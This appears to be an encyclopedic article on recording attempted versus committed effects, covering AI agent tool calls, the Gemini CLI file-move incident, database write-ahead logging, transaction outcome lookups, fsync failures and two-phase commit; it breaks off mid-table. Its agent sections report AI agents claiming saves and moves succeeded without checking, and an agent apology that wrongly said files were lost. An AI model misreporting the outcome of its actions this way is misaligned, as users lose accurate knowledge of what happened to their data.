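# Recording attempted versus committed effects: commit records, transactional outboxes and saga logs

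## Why an issued action is not yet a completed one

Recording attempted versus committed effects means keeping a lasting record that separates what a program tried to do from what actually happened. An effect is a change that an action makes outside the program that issued it, such as a moved file, a card charge or a sent email. A program that issues an action has direct evidence only that it issued the action. The action may fail, partly succeed, or succeed without the reply reaching the program. Database engineers have dealt with this problem since the 1970s. Their standard answer is the commit record, a log entry that, once written to disk, makes a group of changes count as having happened. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which move files and call online services for people and then report the results in ordinary prose.

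An agent here is a language model with access to tools. Osmani's *Gemini CLI Tips and Tricks* describes Google's Gemini CLI as a command-line program that reasons about requests, chooses tools such as shell commands or file edits, and carries out plans of several steps. The model only produces text. A tool call is text in a fixed format that names a tool and its arguments. A separate program, the runtime (sometimes called a harness), extracts the call, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text.

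The Gemini CLI documentation describes how the program handles a tool call. The model requests a tool. If the tool can change files or run shell commands, the program shows the user the details and waits for approval. It then runs the tool and sends the result to the model, which writes the reply that the user sees. Because the user approves the command before it runs, the approval covers only the attempt. The user learns the outcome from a model whose only evidence is the text of the tool result.

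### Seven stages of one action

Suppose someone asks an agent to move budget.xlsx from a laptop to the Archive folder on a company file server. The model chooses this action (intended), the runtime passes the command to the server (sent), the server performs it (executed), the change reaches storage that survives a power cut (durable), the server replies (acknowledged), the calling program records the reply (noted), and the agent tells the person (reported). The command, its effect or the report of its outcome can be lost between one step and the next.

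The model can write that it is moving the spreadsheet without issuing a tool call, or the runtime can crash before it passes the command on. Either way, the spreadsheet is still on the laptop. If the transcript records only the plan, a reader can easily mistake the plan for a completed move, and so can the agent when it resumes the conversation an hour later.

Between sending and executing, the network can drop the request, or the server can refuse it because the folder is read-only. A command can also run but do something other than its author meant. In *[Windows] Agent Shell*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user describes an agent that sent a Windows command to delete one temporary folder. The user says the deletion ran through the whole D: drive because of the way Windows treats a backslash before a closing quotation mark, and that the drive's change journal logged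 about 210,000 deletions in some 40 seconds. This is one user's account of their own machine, but the underlying problem is real, since the caller has a record of the command it sent but not of how the shell interpreted it.

Executing a change does not make it durable. Operating systems usually hold newly written data in memory for some seconds before they copy it to disk. During that time every program on the server can see budget.xlsx in the Archive folder, but a power cut can still erase it. If the caller has already received a "done" and deleted the laptop's copy, the spreadsheet is lost, though the caller's records still list it as archived. Careful servers therefore reply only once the data is on disk, but others reply first for speed, so the stages do not always come in the order given above.

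An acknowledgement is the reply confirming that the server carried out the caller's request. If a file move succeeds but the acknowledgement is lost, the caller gets no reply and will probably treat the move as a failure. If it tries again, the server (or the laptop) returns an error saying that budget.xlsx does not exist, because the first attempt already moved it. The timeout and the error both suggest failure, even though the move succeeded.

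Even after a reply arrives, the runtime may crash before saving it, so that after a restart its records show a command with no result. The runtime may also mangle the reply before passing it to the model. One developer, commenting in a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces, had seen coding tools that did not report a failed terminal command to the model, and tools that cut a command's output down until it was useless.

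The agent then reports to the user, and that report can be wrong. In *[BUG] Persistent Context Broken on Windows*, a user on Google's developer forum describes asking an agent to save a summary to its knowledge base. The agent claimed success, but no file appeared in the folder. This is a false success, an agent's claim that something happened when the state of the system shows otherwise. The post doesn't show which handover went wrong. The model may never have issued the save, or the save may have failed and the model ignored the error, and the user would see the same thing either way.

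### What a transaction adds

Databases close several of these gaps with transactions. A transaction is a group of changes that is atomic, which means that either all of the changes take effect or none does. For example, a transfer between two accounts cannot take money out of one and fail to put it into the other. Transactions are also durable, which means that a crash or a power cut does not undo them once the database has confirmed them. The database provides both properties using a log, a file to which it appends entries, in order, about the changes it is making. After a crash, it finishes the transactions that have a commit record in the log and undoes the rest.

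File operations offer much weaker guarantees. Moving a file within one disk is normally a single atomic rename. Moving it to another disk or machine takes a copy followed by a deletion, and a crash between them leaves both copies. Moving twenty files is twenty separate actions, and if the job stops when the twelfth fails, eleven files are in the new place and nine in the old. A person who asks an agent to tidy up a folder thinks of it as one job, but the shell and the runtime ordinarily treat it as a series of separate actions.

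### The Gemini CLI incident of July 2025

Google released Gemini CLI on 25 June 2025, according to the AI Agent Index's *Gemini CLI* entry. Less than a month later, Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security firm Cyware, was trying it out. Gupta, who is not a developer, described himself as a "curious product manager experimenting with vibe coding" (writing software by instructing a model in plain language), according to a Mashable report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. He published a post titled "I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files" and opened an issue on GitHub. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* (2025) dates the incident to 21 July and links to that issue and to what it calls a purported record of the full session.

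Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was running in and move the files inside it to a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The agent could not rename the folder it was in, so it proposed creating a new folder and moving everything there.

The first command was `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The two dots stand for the parent of the current folder, so `mkdir` should have created the new folder beside the current one. Such a command reports its result through its exit status, which is zero on success, and any error text. The agent went on as if the folder existed, but Gupta later found no such folder.

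The second command was `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. On Windows, the asterisk matches every file in the current folder but no subfolders. The agent then listed the old folder, which now held only subfolders, and began moving them one by one. When Gupta could not find his work, he asked the agent to undo the change. It searched for the new folder, failed to find it, and printed a long apology that included "I have lost your data."

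WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), following Gupta's analysis, identifies the core fault as a missing read-after-write check, or read-back, which is a query made after an action to see whether its effect is present. That is a fair account of the `mkdir` step. After the move, however, the agent did check, but it looked in the old folder instead of the destination. The old folder would contain no files whether the move had succeeded or lost them. Only checking the destination could distinguish the two outcomes, and the agent said in its apology that security constraints prevented it from searching outside the project folder. If the files did land outside that folder, the runtime had let a command write to a place the agent could not inspect.

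The usual explanation for how the files disappeared comes from Gupta's write-up and is repeated by WinBuzzer, but it is weakly supported. When the destination of a Windows `move` does not exist, the command takes the destination as a new name for the file. If `mkdir` had failed, each file would have been renamed "anuraag_xyz project", overwriting the previous one, until only the last remained. Gupta warned his readers that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows tool works and had done this analysis with the help of AI.

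Readers on Hacker News who tested or knew the commands disagreed:

- With several source files and a missing destination, `move` stops with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file".
- It normally asks before it overwrites a file, except when it runs from a batch script (which may be how the agent ran it).
- `mkdir` does not fail silently.
- Had the files overwritten one another, the last should still have been there under the name "anuraag_xyz project", and the session's output listed no such file.

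One reader suggested that the theory could still hold if the agent's software had expanded the asterisk itself and issued a separate `move` for each file, because overwriting would then be possible. The absence of a leftover file is evidence against that version too.

The last comment in the thread matters most. It quotes a follow-up that Gupta posted on the GitHub issue: "I did find these files in the C:\ root upon a deeper search." He apologised for the alarm and added that he still thought the bug was valid, though much less severe. The quotation is secondhand and calls for some caution, but the comment links to the issue. It also fits the readers' objections, since files that had moved to an unexpected place would leave no leftover behind. Gupta probably lost no files.

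It remains unclear how the files got there. The quoted sentence does not show whether they lay loose in C:\ or inside a folder with the requested name. `mkdir` may have failed, as the agent supposed in its apology, or it may have created the folder in the wrong place because the runtime started the command outside the project folder, as one reader guessed. The record firmly supports only the request, the two commands, an old folder without its files, no new folder where one should have been, and an agent that carried on regardless. The failure of `mkdir` and the overwriting are both inferences, and the overwriting probably did not happen.

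The published records of the incident match the story as Gupta first told it. The AI Incident Database describes moves that "overwrote all but one file", and OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), whose summary is labelled "AI generated", lists "irreversible data loss". The agent's apology is no better as evidence. Its central claim, that the `mkdir` command "likely" failed, is a guess, and the model wrote the apology from the same session text that Gupta could read. If the files were in C:\ all along, the agent was wrong to say it had lost them, just as it had been wrong to assume that the move had worked.

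### A call that succeeds without the caller learning of it

The opposite error is common wherever programs communicate over a network. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer $40 through the service's API (the interface other programs use to send it requests). The service charges the card after two seconds and sends an acknowledgement, but the connection drops before it arrives. The agent stops waiting after 30 seconds. It has only a timeout, which several different sequences of events could have caused.

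| What happened | Card at 30 seconds | If the caller retries | If the caller gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request never arrived | No charge | One charge, as intended | The customer never pays |
| The service charged the card and the reply got lost | One charge | Two charges | The customer has paid, and the caller's books show nothing |
| The service charged the card and crashed before it saved the order | One charge, no order | Two charges, one order | The customer has paid for nothing |
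| The request is waiting in a queue and the service will act at 45 seconds | No charge yet | Two charges | A charge appears that nobody is expecting |

When the caller doesn't know whether an action took effect, it has no safe default. Retrying is harmless only if the action is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice leaves the same state as doing it once. Setting a customer's address to a given value is idempotent, but charging $40 is not. Moving a file is an intermediate case, since a second attempt usually leaves the state unchanged but returns an error instead of a success.

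The caller also cannot simply cancel. A committed charge calls for compensation, a new action that counteracts the earlier one, in this case a refund. Compensation does not erase the charge, so the customer's statement will show both entries, and some effects, such as a sent email, cannot really be undone. Compensation also assumes that the charge went through. If the request never arrived, a $40 refund gives the customer money they never paid.

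Gupta later said his files were on the disk the whole time, so anyone who searched the drive could have found them. Checking is less conclusive for the payment. If the caller asks the service at 31 seconds whether the charge exists, the answer is "no" both when the request never arrived and when it is still in the queue and will commit 14 seconds later. The second case is a late commit, meaning that the request takes effect after its caller has stopped waiting.

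## How a database records that a change took effect

A database that loses power in the middle of a transfer is in a position much like that of the caller in the payment example. Some of its changes reached the disk and others did not, and the data files alone do not show which. It can still recover because it writes a description of each change to its log before it changes the data on disk. This technique, called write-ahead logging, was already in commercial use when *Notes on data base operating systems* (Gray, 1978) cited an IBM product manual that briefly describes it.

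### The order of writes

A database keeps its data on disk in fixed-size blocks called pages. To change an account balance, it reads the page that holds the balance into memory, alters it there and writes it back later. Write-ahead logging adds two conditions. A changed page may not replace the old one on disk until the log entry that describes the change is on disk. A transaction is not complete until its commit record and all its earlier log entries are on disk. *ARIES*, a 1992 paper from IBM by Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, sets out both conditions and a recovery method that many later databases adopted in some form.

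Without the condition on pages, a crash could leave half a transfer in the data file and no record of the previous balance. With respect to the disk, each of these entries is therefore an intent record, which is a durable note of an action, written before the action runs.

Once a transaction's log records are on disk, the database can reply to the client while the changed pages are still only in memory. Postgres Pro's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)*, a vendor's edition of the PostgreSQL manual, explains that the server doesn't have to write the pages at every commit, because it can redo any missing change from the log. Appending to one file is also much faster than updating pages scattered across a disk.

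As a result, the data files are normally out of date and may contain changes from transactions that never finish. A textbook chapter, LibreTexts' *All-Or-Nothing Atomicity II*, therefore treats the log as "the authoritative record of the outcome" and the stored data as a copy that the database can rebuild from the log.

### Two transfers and a crash

Suppose Ana transfers $100 to Ben (transaction T1) while Cara transfers $50 to Dev (T2), and each balance is stored on its own page. ARIES numbers log entries in increasing order, and each page stores the number of the last entry that changed it. An update entry records the transaction, the page, the old and new values, and a pointer to the same transaction's previous entry.

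| Entry | Transaction | Content | Previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Checkpoint: no transactions running, no changed pages waiting in memory | none |
| 2 | T1 | Ana: 500 → 400 | none |
| 3 | T2 | Cara: 300 → 250 | none |
| 4 | T1 | Ben: 200 → 300 | 2 |
| 5 | T1 | Commit | 4 |
| 6 | T2 | Dev: 80 → 130 | 3 |
| 7 | T2 | Commit | 6 |

The power fails after entry 6 reaches the disk but before entry 7 does. The database had already forced the log to disk at entry 5 and confirmed Ana's transfer, but T2's program has received no reply. A background process had copied Ben's and Cara's pages to disk, but not Ana's or Dev's, so the data files contain half of each transfer and $50 too much in total.

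| Account | Before the transfers | On disk at the crash | After redo | After undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 500 | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Ben | 200 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Cara | 300 | 250 | 250 | 300 |
| Dev | 80 | 80 | 130 | 80 |
| Total | 1,080 | 1,130 | 1,080 | 1,080 |

Recovery reads the log in three passes. The analysis pass reads from the checkpoint to the end of the log. It finds a commit record for T1. It finds entries 3 and 6 for T2 but no commit record, so it marks T2 for undoing. It also lists the pages that may be out of date on disk (here all four) and the earliest change that any of them may lack (entry 2).

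The redo pass goes forward from entry 2 and compares each entry's number with the number on the page. Ana's page has a number from before the checkpoint, so recovery sets her balance to 400. Ben's page already has number 4 and Cara's has 3, so recovery changes neither. Dev's page lacks entry 6, so recovery sets his balance to 130, even though the undo pass will reverse this change. Mohan and colleagues call this "repeating history". It restores every page to the state it had in memory when the power failed, so the undo pass can work backwards without checking which changes are present.

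The undo pass follows T2's entries back from entry 6. It returns Dev's balance to 80 and logs this as entry 7, which also records entry 3 as the next one to undo. Then it returns Cara's balance to 300 and logs that as entry 8. ARIES calls entries 7 and 8 compensation log records. Unlike a refund, they reverse a change that never committed.

If the power fails again between entries 7 and 8, the next recovery reads in entry 7 that entry 3 comes next and continues from there, without undoing Dev's deposit twice. A second undo would be harmless in this example because the log stores the old balance. But a log can also store an operation such as "add 50", and subtracting 50 twice would leave Dev with $30. According to Mohan and colleagues, several commercial systems of the time undid the same change more than once or reversed their own reversals, which had caused "severe problems in real-life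 customer situations".

Whether a transfer survives a crash depends on whether its commit record reached the disk. If the power instead fails between entries 4 and 5, recovery undoes both transfers, even though T1 had logged both its updates. If it fails just after entry 7 reaches the disk, both transfers survive, even if none of the four pages had been written back.

If a crash interrupts a transaction, the database has no record of the failure, so recovery has to infer it from the missing commit record. The inference is safe only once the transaction has stopped running, since a live transaction has no commit record either. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, works this way even though it has no undo pass. It stores a changed row as a new version beside the old one and ignores versions whose transaction did not commit. Geoghegan, in *pgsql*, a note on a change to the PostgreSQL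 source code, warns that the internal function that tests whether a transaction aborted returns false for one that was running during a crash. Code that needs to know whether a transaction aborted must check that it is no longer running and did not commit.

This works only for changes that the database can undo or redo. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, calls these protected actions and contrasts them with real actions, such as a cash dispenser paying out notes, which nothing can undo. Gray's solution is for the transaction to log the real actions it intends, and for the system to carry them out only after the commit record exists. If a crash intervenes, recovery works through the logged actions. Each has a sequence number, so the dispenser can recognise and discard repeats if it remembers which numbers it has already handled.

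### When the reply to COMMIT gets lost

Suppose the machine stays up, but the connection drops after the database writes entry 5 and before Ana's program receives the acknowledgement. The log records the outcome, but the program receives only an error. *DBMS_APP_CONT*, in Oracle's database reference manual, states that a disconnection error "provides no insight as to whether the transaction committed". The program would get the same error if the COMMIT command had never reached the database. The Build's *commitment issues*, a blog post about PostgreSQL, describes the same dilemma as the unanswered $40 charge, using an update that adds 100,000 to a balance.

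PostgreSQL has let clients look up a transaction's outcome since version 10, released in 2017. The client makes its changes, calls `pg_current_xact_id()` to get the transaction's ID, and stores the ID before sending COMMIT. If the connection breaks, the client reconnects and passes the ID to `pg_xact_status()`. The original function names, `txid_current` and `txid_status`, still work. A client that could crash has to store the ID somewhere that will survive the crash, such as a file. If the connection breaks before the client has the ID, the client has not yet sent COMMIT, so the transaction cannot have committed.

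The alternative at the time was two-phase commit, a protocol for transactions across several systems, which adds a round trip to every transaction. EDB, a company that develops PostgreSQL, points out that the lookup adds one only after a failure. Its engineers also wanted the server to send the ID to the client automatically, but they had not built this when they introduced the feature, so the client had to request it.

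The proposal for the function, *[PATCH] Transaction traceability*, lists four possible results. "Committed" and "aborted" are final. "In progress" is not, because the server may not have noticed the broken connection yet or may still be working on the COMMIT. If a client treats "in progress" as a failure and retries, the late commit described earlier could result in two transfers.

The fourth result is null, for a transaction so old that PostgreSQL has discarded its status. When adding the function, Haas wrote in *pgsql* that the lookup works "provided that you don't wait too long to ask". A client that gets a null still doesn't know whether its transaction committed. *BUG #18212* describes a very old transaction that was reported as "in progress" instead of null. The reporter had to force the server's transaction counter forward with a repair tool to reproduce the bug, so few clients will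 encounter it, but one that did could wait forever.

Oracle's equivalent is Transaction Guard, available since version 12c. Oracle's *Using Transaction Guard* explains that the commit message sent to the client "is not durable". Oracle therefore gives each transaction a logical transaction ID and saves that ID in the database as part of the commit. The client's database driver keeps a copy in its connection object, so the application need not request the ID before each COMMIT. After an outage, the application takes the ID from the dead connection, opens a new one and calls the procedure `GET_LTXID_OUTCOME`.

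Oracle's procedure returns two values. The first is whether the transaction committed. If it did not, the procedure also blocks the ID so that work still in flight can no longer commit under it. The client can then safely try again, whereas PostgreSQL's "in progress" leaves open whether the transaction will commit. The second value is whether the original call finished returning its information, since a transaction can commit without the client receiving something it needs, such as the number of rows changed.

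An administrator has to enable Transaction Guard and grant the application permission to use the procedure. The driver keeps its copy of the ID in memory, so if the client machine crashes, the application needs a copy it saved elsewhere. According to Oracle's *OCI-14913*, Transaction Guard does not support distributed transactions that use two-phase commit under the XA standard.

### Acknowledgements that run ahead of the disk

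Both lookups rely on committed transactions being durable, but a database can be configured so that they aren't always. Waiting for the disk at every commit is slow, so PostgreSQL has a setting, `synchronous_commit`, that can turn the wait off. The server then acknowledges a COMMIT immediately, and a background process writes the commit record to disk shortly afterwards. The longest gap is nominally three times `wal_writer_delay`, or 0.6 seconds at the default of 200 milliseconds, provided the operating system runs the background process on time.

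If the server crashes during the gap, it loses the transaction. PostgreSQL's documentation calls such transactions "allegedly-committed". The accounts still balance, because the whole transfer disappears as if it had aborted, but Ana has already seen it confirmed. Calling `pg_xact_status()` during the gap would not have helped, because the server already counts the transaction as committed in memory. The setting can apply to individual transactions, so a bank can wait for the disk on transfers and skip the wait for page-view counts, where losing half a second of data hardly matters.

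### The fsync errors of 2018

Even a database that waits for the disk relies on the operating system to report correctly what reached it. A program calls `fsync` to write a file's data from the operating system's cache to disk, and waits until that is done. Despair Labs' *fsync() after open() is an elaborate no-op* (2025) notes that the rules for `fsync` do not define the state of the data after the call returns an error. PostgreSQL's developers had assumed that they could call `fsync` again after an error.

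In March 2018 Craig Ringer, one of those developers, reported on the project's mailing list that this assumption could lose data. The sequence ran as follows:

1. PostgreSQL wrote changed pages to the operating system's cache. At the next checkpoint it called `fsync` on the data files.
2. The disk write failed and `fsync` returned an error. PostgreSQL abandoned the checkpoint, intending to retry.
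3. Linux, having reported the error, marked the cached pages as clean, meaning that they no longer needed writing.
4. PostgreSQL called `fsync` again. Linux found nothing left to write and returned success.
5. PostgreSQL completed the checkpoint and reused the space of the older log entries, which were the only remaining means of rebuilding the lost pages.

A transfer could thus have an intact commit record on disk and still lose its effect, and nothing in the database would show the loss. The retry caused this by turning a reported failure into an apparent success.

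A participant in the mailing-list thread *Postgres, fsync, and OSs (specifically linux)* gave reasons for Linux's behavior. By the time an error reaches the application, lower layers have already retried, so writing the same data again will rarely work. If Linux kept all the unwritten data in memory, a broken disk could make the machine run out of memory. The participant conceded that this argument is much weaker against keeping only the error, though a permanent error would make it hard for a program ever to recover.

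PostgreSQL fixed this in February 2019 by no longer retrying a failed `fsync`. When the call fails on a data file, the server now deliberately crashes and runs recovery. Because the failed checkpoint never completed, the log still holds every change made since the last successful checkpoint, and the redo pass writes the pages again. An administrator can restore the old behaviour, but this makes sense only on an operating system that keeps the unwritten data. The PostgreSQL wiki page *Fsync Errors* records similar changes in the storage engines of MySQL and MongoDB.

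Rebello, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Can Applications Recover from fsync Failures?*, tested how well such remedies work. They made selected disk writes fail beneath three Linux file systems (ext4, XFS and Btrfs) and recorded how each responded. Then they ran five applications (PostgreSQL, LMDB, LevelDB, SQLite and Redis) on a simulated file system that reproduced those responses.

All three file systems marked the pages clean after a failed flush. Ext4 and XFS kept the new data in memory although the disk had the old data, while Btrfs went back to the old version. They also differed in when they reported the failure. In one of its modes, ext4 returned success from the failed `fsync` and reported the error only at the next call. Rebello and colleagues concluded that none of the applications' strategies was sufficient, and that a failed flush could still lead to lost or corrupted data.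 Redis ignored the error and reported to its clients that the write had succeeded.

Crashing the database on purpose also has a weakness, because restarting it does not restart the machine. The operating system's cache survives, and recovery reads the log through that cache. On ext4 or XFS, recovery can find a commit record there that never reached the disk. It then treats the transaction as committed, although the client has seen an error, and the transaction can be lost if the machine loses power soon afterwards. It is unclear how often this happens outside a simulation. LMDB commits by writing a single page, and it is doubtful that this write would fail in the way the tests assumed.

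OpenZFS, another file system, is designed so that `fsync` never returns an error. If the disks fail, `fsync` waits, forever if necessary, until someone repairs them. But Despair Labs' *Why fsync() on OpenZFS can’t fail (and what happens when it does)* (2024) describes rare cases in which the storage came back without the data and `fsync` returned success anyway. In such a case, a database running on OpenZFS would acknowledge a transaction whose commit record was not on any disk.

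## When the outcome is unknown: two-phase commit and the in-doubt state

After a crash, a single database can resolve an interrupted transfer from its own log. If Ana and Ben have accounts at different banks, the evidence is in two logs on two machines. Each bank can learn what the other's log contains only through messages, which can get lost.

### The two generals problem

Gray posed this difficulty as a puzzle in 1978. In the version Halpern and Moses (1990) give in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops, with the enemy in the valley below. The divisions win if both attack at once, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the messenger may get lost or be captured.

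General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know this and won't attack without confirmation, so B sends back an acknowledgement. Now B doesn't know whether A will attack, because A will do so only if the acknowledgement arrives. A can acknowledge the acknowledgement, but whoever sends the latest message never knows whether it arrived.

Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some exchange could, and take the one that needs the fewest delivered messages. The sender of its final message attacks without knowing whether that message arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the receiver must attack whether or not it arrived. The exchange would therefore work without the final message, which contradicts the choice of the one needing the fewest. This argument rules out every exchange except one with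 no messages, in which B never hears of the plan.

*An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) sets out the conditions under which the classic result holds. The generals must decide within a fixed number of rounds of messages, and the network may lose every message. Under these conditions, the only way to guarantee that neither general attacks alone is for neither ever to attack.

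A can still be certain that B has the plan once B's acknowledgement arrives. The caller in the $40 payment example needs only this, since a reply shows that the service made the charge. A can also make it unlikely that B misses the plan. If A sends ten messengers and attacks regardless, and each has an independent one-in-two chance of getting through, B misses the plan about once in a thousand times. The two sides can also reach the same outcome eventually if they give up the deadline and messages get through in the end. Two-phase commit, the standard protocol for a transaction that spans several databases, gives up the deadline.

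### Two-phase commit, record by record

Suppose Ana has $500 at North Bank, Ben has $200 at South Bank, and a program transfers $100 from her account to his. A process called the coordinator runs two-phase commit, and the two banks' databases are the participants. *Transaction Management in the R\* Distributed Database Management System* (Mohan, Lindsay and Obermarck, 1986) specifies which log records each party writes. Some of these are forced, meaning the process waits until the record is on disk before continuing.

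1. Each bank makes its change provisionally, so that it can still undo it. The coordinator then sends both banks a PREPARE message.
2. A bank that is willing to commit forces a prepare record and then votes yes. The record names the coordinator and the exclusive locks that the transaction holds. A bank that is unwilling forces an abort record, votes no, undoes its change and forgets the transaction.
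3. If both banks vote yes, the coordinator forces a commit record that lists the participants. The transfer has now committed, and the coordinator can tell Ana so. If either bank votes no or fails before voting, the coordinator forces an abort record instead.
4. The coordinator sends out its decision. On receiving COMMIT, each bank forces its own commit record, sends an acknowledgement and releases its locks.
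5. Once it has both acknowledgements, the coordinator writes an end record, without forcing it, and forgets the transaction.

Now suppose the coordinator and South Bank crash at the same moment, while North Bank has voted yes and stays up. The table shows what the two logs contain, depending on the last step before the crash.

| Last step before the crash | Coordinator's log | South Bank's log | After both restart |
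|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator sends PREPARE | Nothing | At most the update to Ben's balance | South Bank undoes any update. North Bank asks the coordinator and gets "abort" |
| South Bank forces its prepare record and votes yes | Nothing | Update, prepare | Both banks ask the coordinator and get "abort" |
| Coordinator forces its commit record | Commit | Update, prepare | Coordinator sends COMMIT, and both banks commit |
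| South Bank forces its commit record | Commit | Update, prepare, commit | Coordinator resends COMMIT until it has both acknowledgements |
| Coordinator writes its end record | Commit, end | Update, prepare, commit | Nothing, or another round of COMMIT if the end record never reached the disk |

South Bank's log is the same in the second and third rows, but the transfer aborts in one and commits in the other. A participant that has a prepare record but hasn't received the decision is in doubt. It must not decide alone, because either choice could contradict what North Bank has already done to Ana's account.

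A bank may abort a transaction at any time until it votes yes. After that it can't abort on its own, so it must write the prepare record before voting. If South Bank voted and then crashed before writing the record, it would find an ordinary unfinished transaction on restart and undo it, even though the coordinator might already have committed the transfer because of that vote.

If only South Bank fails, the coordinator can still finish the protocol. It aborts the transfer if it is waiting for South Bank's vote, and keeps resending the decision if it is waiting for an acknowledgement. If only the coordinator fails, a bank that has not voted can abort, but a bank that has voted yes must wait. South Bank could ask North Bank for the outcome, although in the protocol that Mohan, Lindsay and Obermarck describe, participants talk only to the coordinator. Asking would help if North Bank had received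 the decision or had not yet voted. If North Bank is also in doubt, neither bank can determine the outcome. If North Bank has crashed along with the coordinator, South Bank cannot rule out that North Bank had already committed.

While South Bank waits for the coordinator's answer, it has to keep Ben's account locked because it may still have to set the balance to $300 or restore it to $200. Meanwhile, Ben cannot withdraw money or receive another payment, and if the database makes readers wait for locks, he cannot see his balance either. The prepare record lists the locks so that recovery can take them again after a restart.

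Mohan, Lindsay and Obermarck judged that complicated protocols for such rare failures were not worth the overhead they add to normal operation. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, instead proposed Paxos Commit, which replaces the single coordinator with a group of machines that agree on the outcome. According to The Morning Paper's 2016 summary of that work, consensus algorithms tolerate F failures among 2F+1 instances, so a group of three can keep working after losing one. This makes long waits rarer, but a bank that loses contact with the group still has to wait.

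### Reading a missing record as an outcome

In the second row of the table, the coordinator answers "abort" although its log contains nothing about the transfer. This is safe because the coordinator forgets a committed transaction only after every participant has acknowledged the decision, and each participant forces its own commit record to disk before acknowledging. If a bank still has to ask, the coordinator cannot have committed the transfer and then forgotten it. It must have crashed before deciding, so no participant can have committed.

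Presumed abort extends this reasoning to every aborted transaction. The coordinator doesn't force an abort record or collect acknowledgements. It deletes its information about the transaction. Lampson and Lomet (1993), in *A New Presumed Commit Optimization for Two Phase Commit*, explain that a transaction has only two possible outcomes and the coordinator always has a record of the commits, so any transaction without a record has aborted. The coordinator keeps transactions that are still collecting votes in an in-memory table, so it doesn't presume that they aborted. Similarly, a missing commit record in a single database means the transaction aborted only if it is no longer in progress.

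Presumed commit reverses the convention and treats a missing record as a commit. That would be wrong if the coordinator crashed during voting, so the coordinator must force-write a record of the transaction and its participants before it asks anyone to prepare. In return, participants need not acknowledge a commit, which is the usual outcome.

The same missing record can therefore mean "aborted" in one coordinator's log and "committed" in another's. Both interpretations are reliable only if the log is intact. If an administrator replaces a broken coordinator with a new one with an empty log, presumed abort will give the wrong answer for any committed transfer whose outcome has not yet reached one of the banks.

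### Settling an in-doubt transaction by force

A coordinator may stay down for hours, and Red Hat's *Non-Atomic Transactions and Heuristic Outcomes* warns that participants can remain blocked indefinitely. Many systems therefore let a prepared participant commit or roll back without the coordinator's decision. X/Open's *Distributed Transaction Processing* (1991), which specifies the XA interface between coordinators and databases, calls this a heuristic decision. Either software or a person may make this decision, and software may do so after a timeout. MarkLogic's database documentation, *Understanding Heuristic Completion*, applies the term to manually forcing a prepared transaction to complete.

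Suppose the coordinator forces its commit record, North Bank takes $100 from Ana, and the coordinator's machine fails before South Bank receives the decision. Ben complains that his account is locked, so an operator at South Bank rolls the transaction back to unlock it. Ana now has $400 and Ben $200, so $100 has vanished. Manually committing would have been right, but if the coordinator had aborted, it would have left Ana with $500 and Ben with $300. The operator cannot tell from South Bank's log whether the coordinator committed or aborted.

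According to Hitachi's *OpenTP1 Version 7 Programming Guide*, after a communication error between machines, someone has to settle the transaction on each machine by command, and one part may commit while another rolls back. Red Hat advises using heuristic decisions only in exceptional circumstances.

XA limits the damage by requiring the participant to record the forced decision and report it when the coordinator makes contact, even if it matches the coordinator's own decision. The participant may discard the record only when the coordinator makes a separate call, `xa_forget`. If South Bank's log had shown only an ordinary rollback, the missing $100 might have gone unnoticed until the two banks compared their accounts weeks later.

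The specification gives four return codes for these cases. A "branch" is one participant's part of the transaction.

| Code | What happened to the branch | Result if the coordinator had decided to commit |
|---|---|---|
| `XA_HEURCOM` | The participant committed it | The outcomes match |
| `XA_HEURRB` | The participant rolled it back | This branch contradicts the decision |
| `XA_HEURMIX` | The participant committed part of it and rolled back the rest | This branch partly contradicts the decision |
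| `XA_HEURHAZ` | Because of a failure, the participant may have completed it heuristically | Unknown until someone inspects the data |

In the example, South Bank returns `XA_HEURRB`, and someone has to credit Ben's account by hand. `XA_HEURHAZ`, known as a hazard, is much less informative because the record of the forced decision is uncertain.

These codes go to the coordinator, and the program that asked for the transfer may never see them. Oracle's *Heuristic Decision Errors* describes a setting that returns control to the application before the second phase, when the participants carry out the commit. The application can then show Ana a completed transfer without learning that South Bank rolled its part back. Under another setting, the application waits for the second phase and receives one error for a heuristic decision and a different one for a hazard.

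### How Jepsen records an operation that may have happened

Jepsen, a project that tests the safety of distributed systems, constantly faces unknown outcomes because it causes faults on purpose. Several clients send operations to a database while another process disrupts it. Jepsen records everything the clients did in an ordered log called a history, and a program called a checker then tests whether the history violates the database's guarantees.

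Each operation has an `invoke` entry when it starts and normally a second entry for its result. A result of `ok` means the operation took effect, `fail` means it definitely did not, and `info` means it may or may not have. In an example from Jepsen's documentation, a transaction writes the same key twice, the database rejects it with a "duplicate key" error, and the client records `fail`. A timeout normally calls for `info`. Antithesis' *A distributed systems reliability glossary* calls a timeout an indefinite error, since the operation may or may not have taken effect, as with the unanswered $40 charge.

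Because an `info` operation has no completion time, Jepsen's *Consistency Models* treats it as overlapping with every operation that starts later. The checker may therefore place its effect at any point after its start, or assume it had no effect.

Take a database that stores a single number, initially 0, and promises that every read returns the latest value written. Four things happen in turn:

1. Client A writes 1 and gets a confirmation.
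2. Client B writes 2 and times out.
3. Client C reads the number and gets 1.
4. Client C reads it again and gets 2.

The database has met its guarantee, because B's write was a late commit that took effect between C's two reads. Whether the checker accepts this history depends on how the test recorded the timeout.

| Result recorded for B's write | What the checker has to assume | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
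| `fail` | Nobody ever wrote 2, so the second read returned a value from nowhere | Violation (wrong) |
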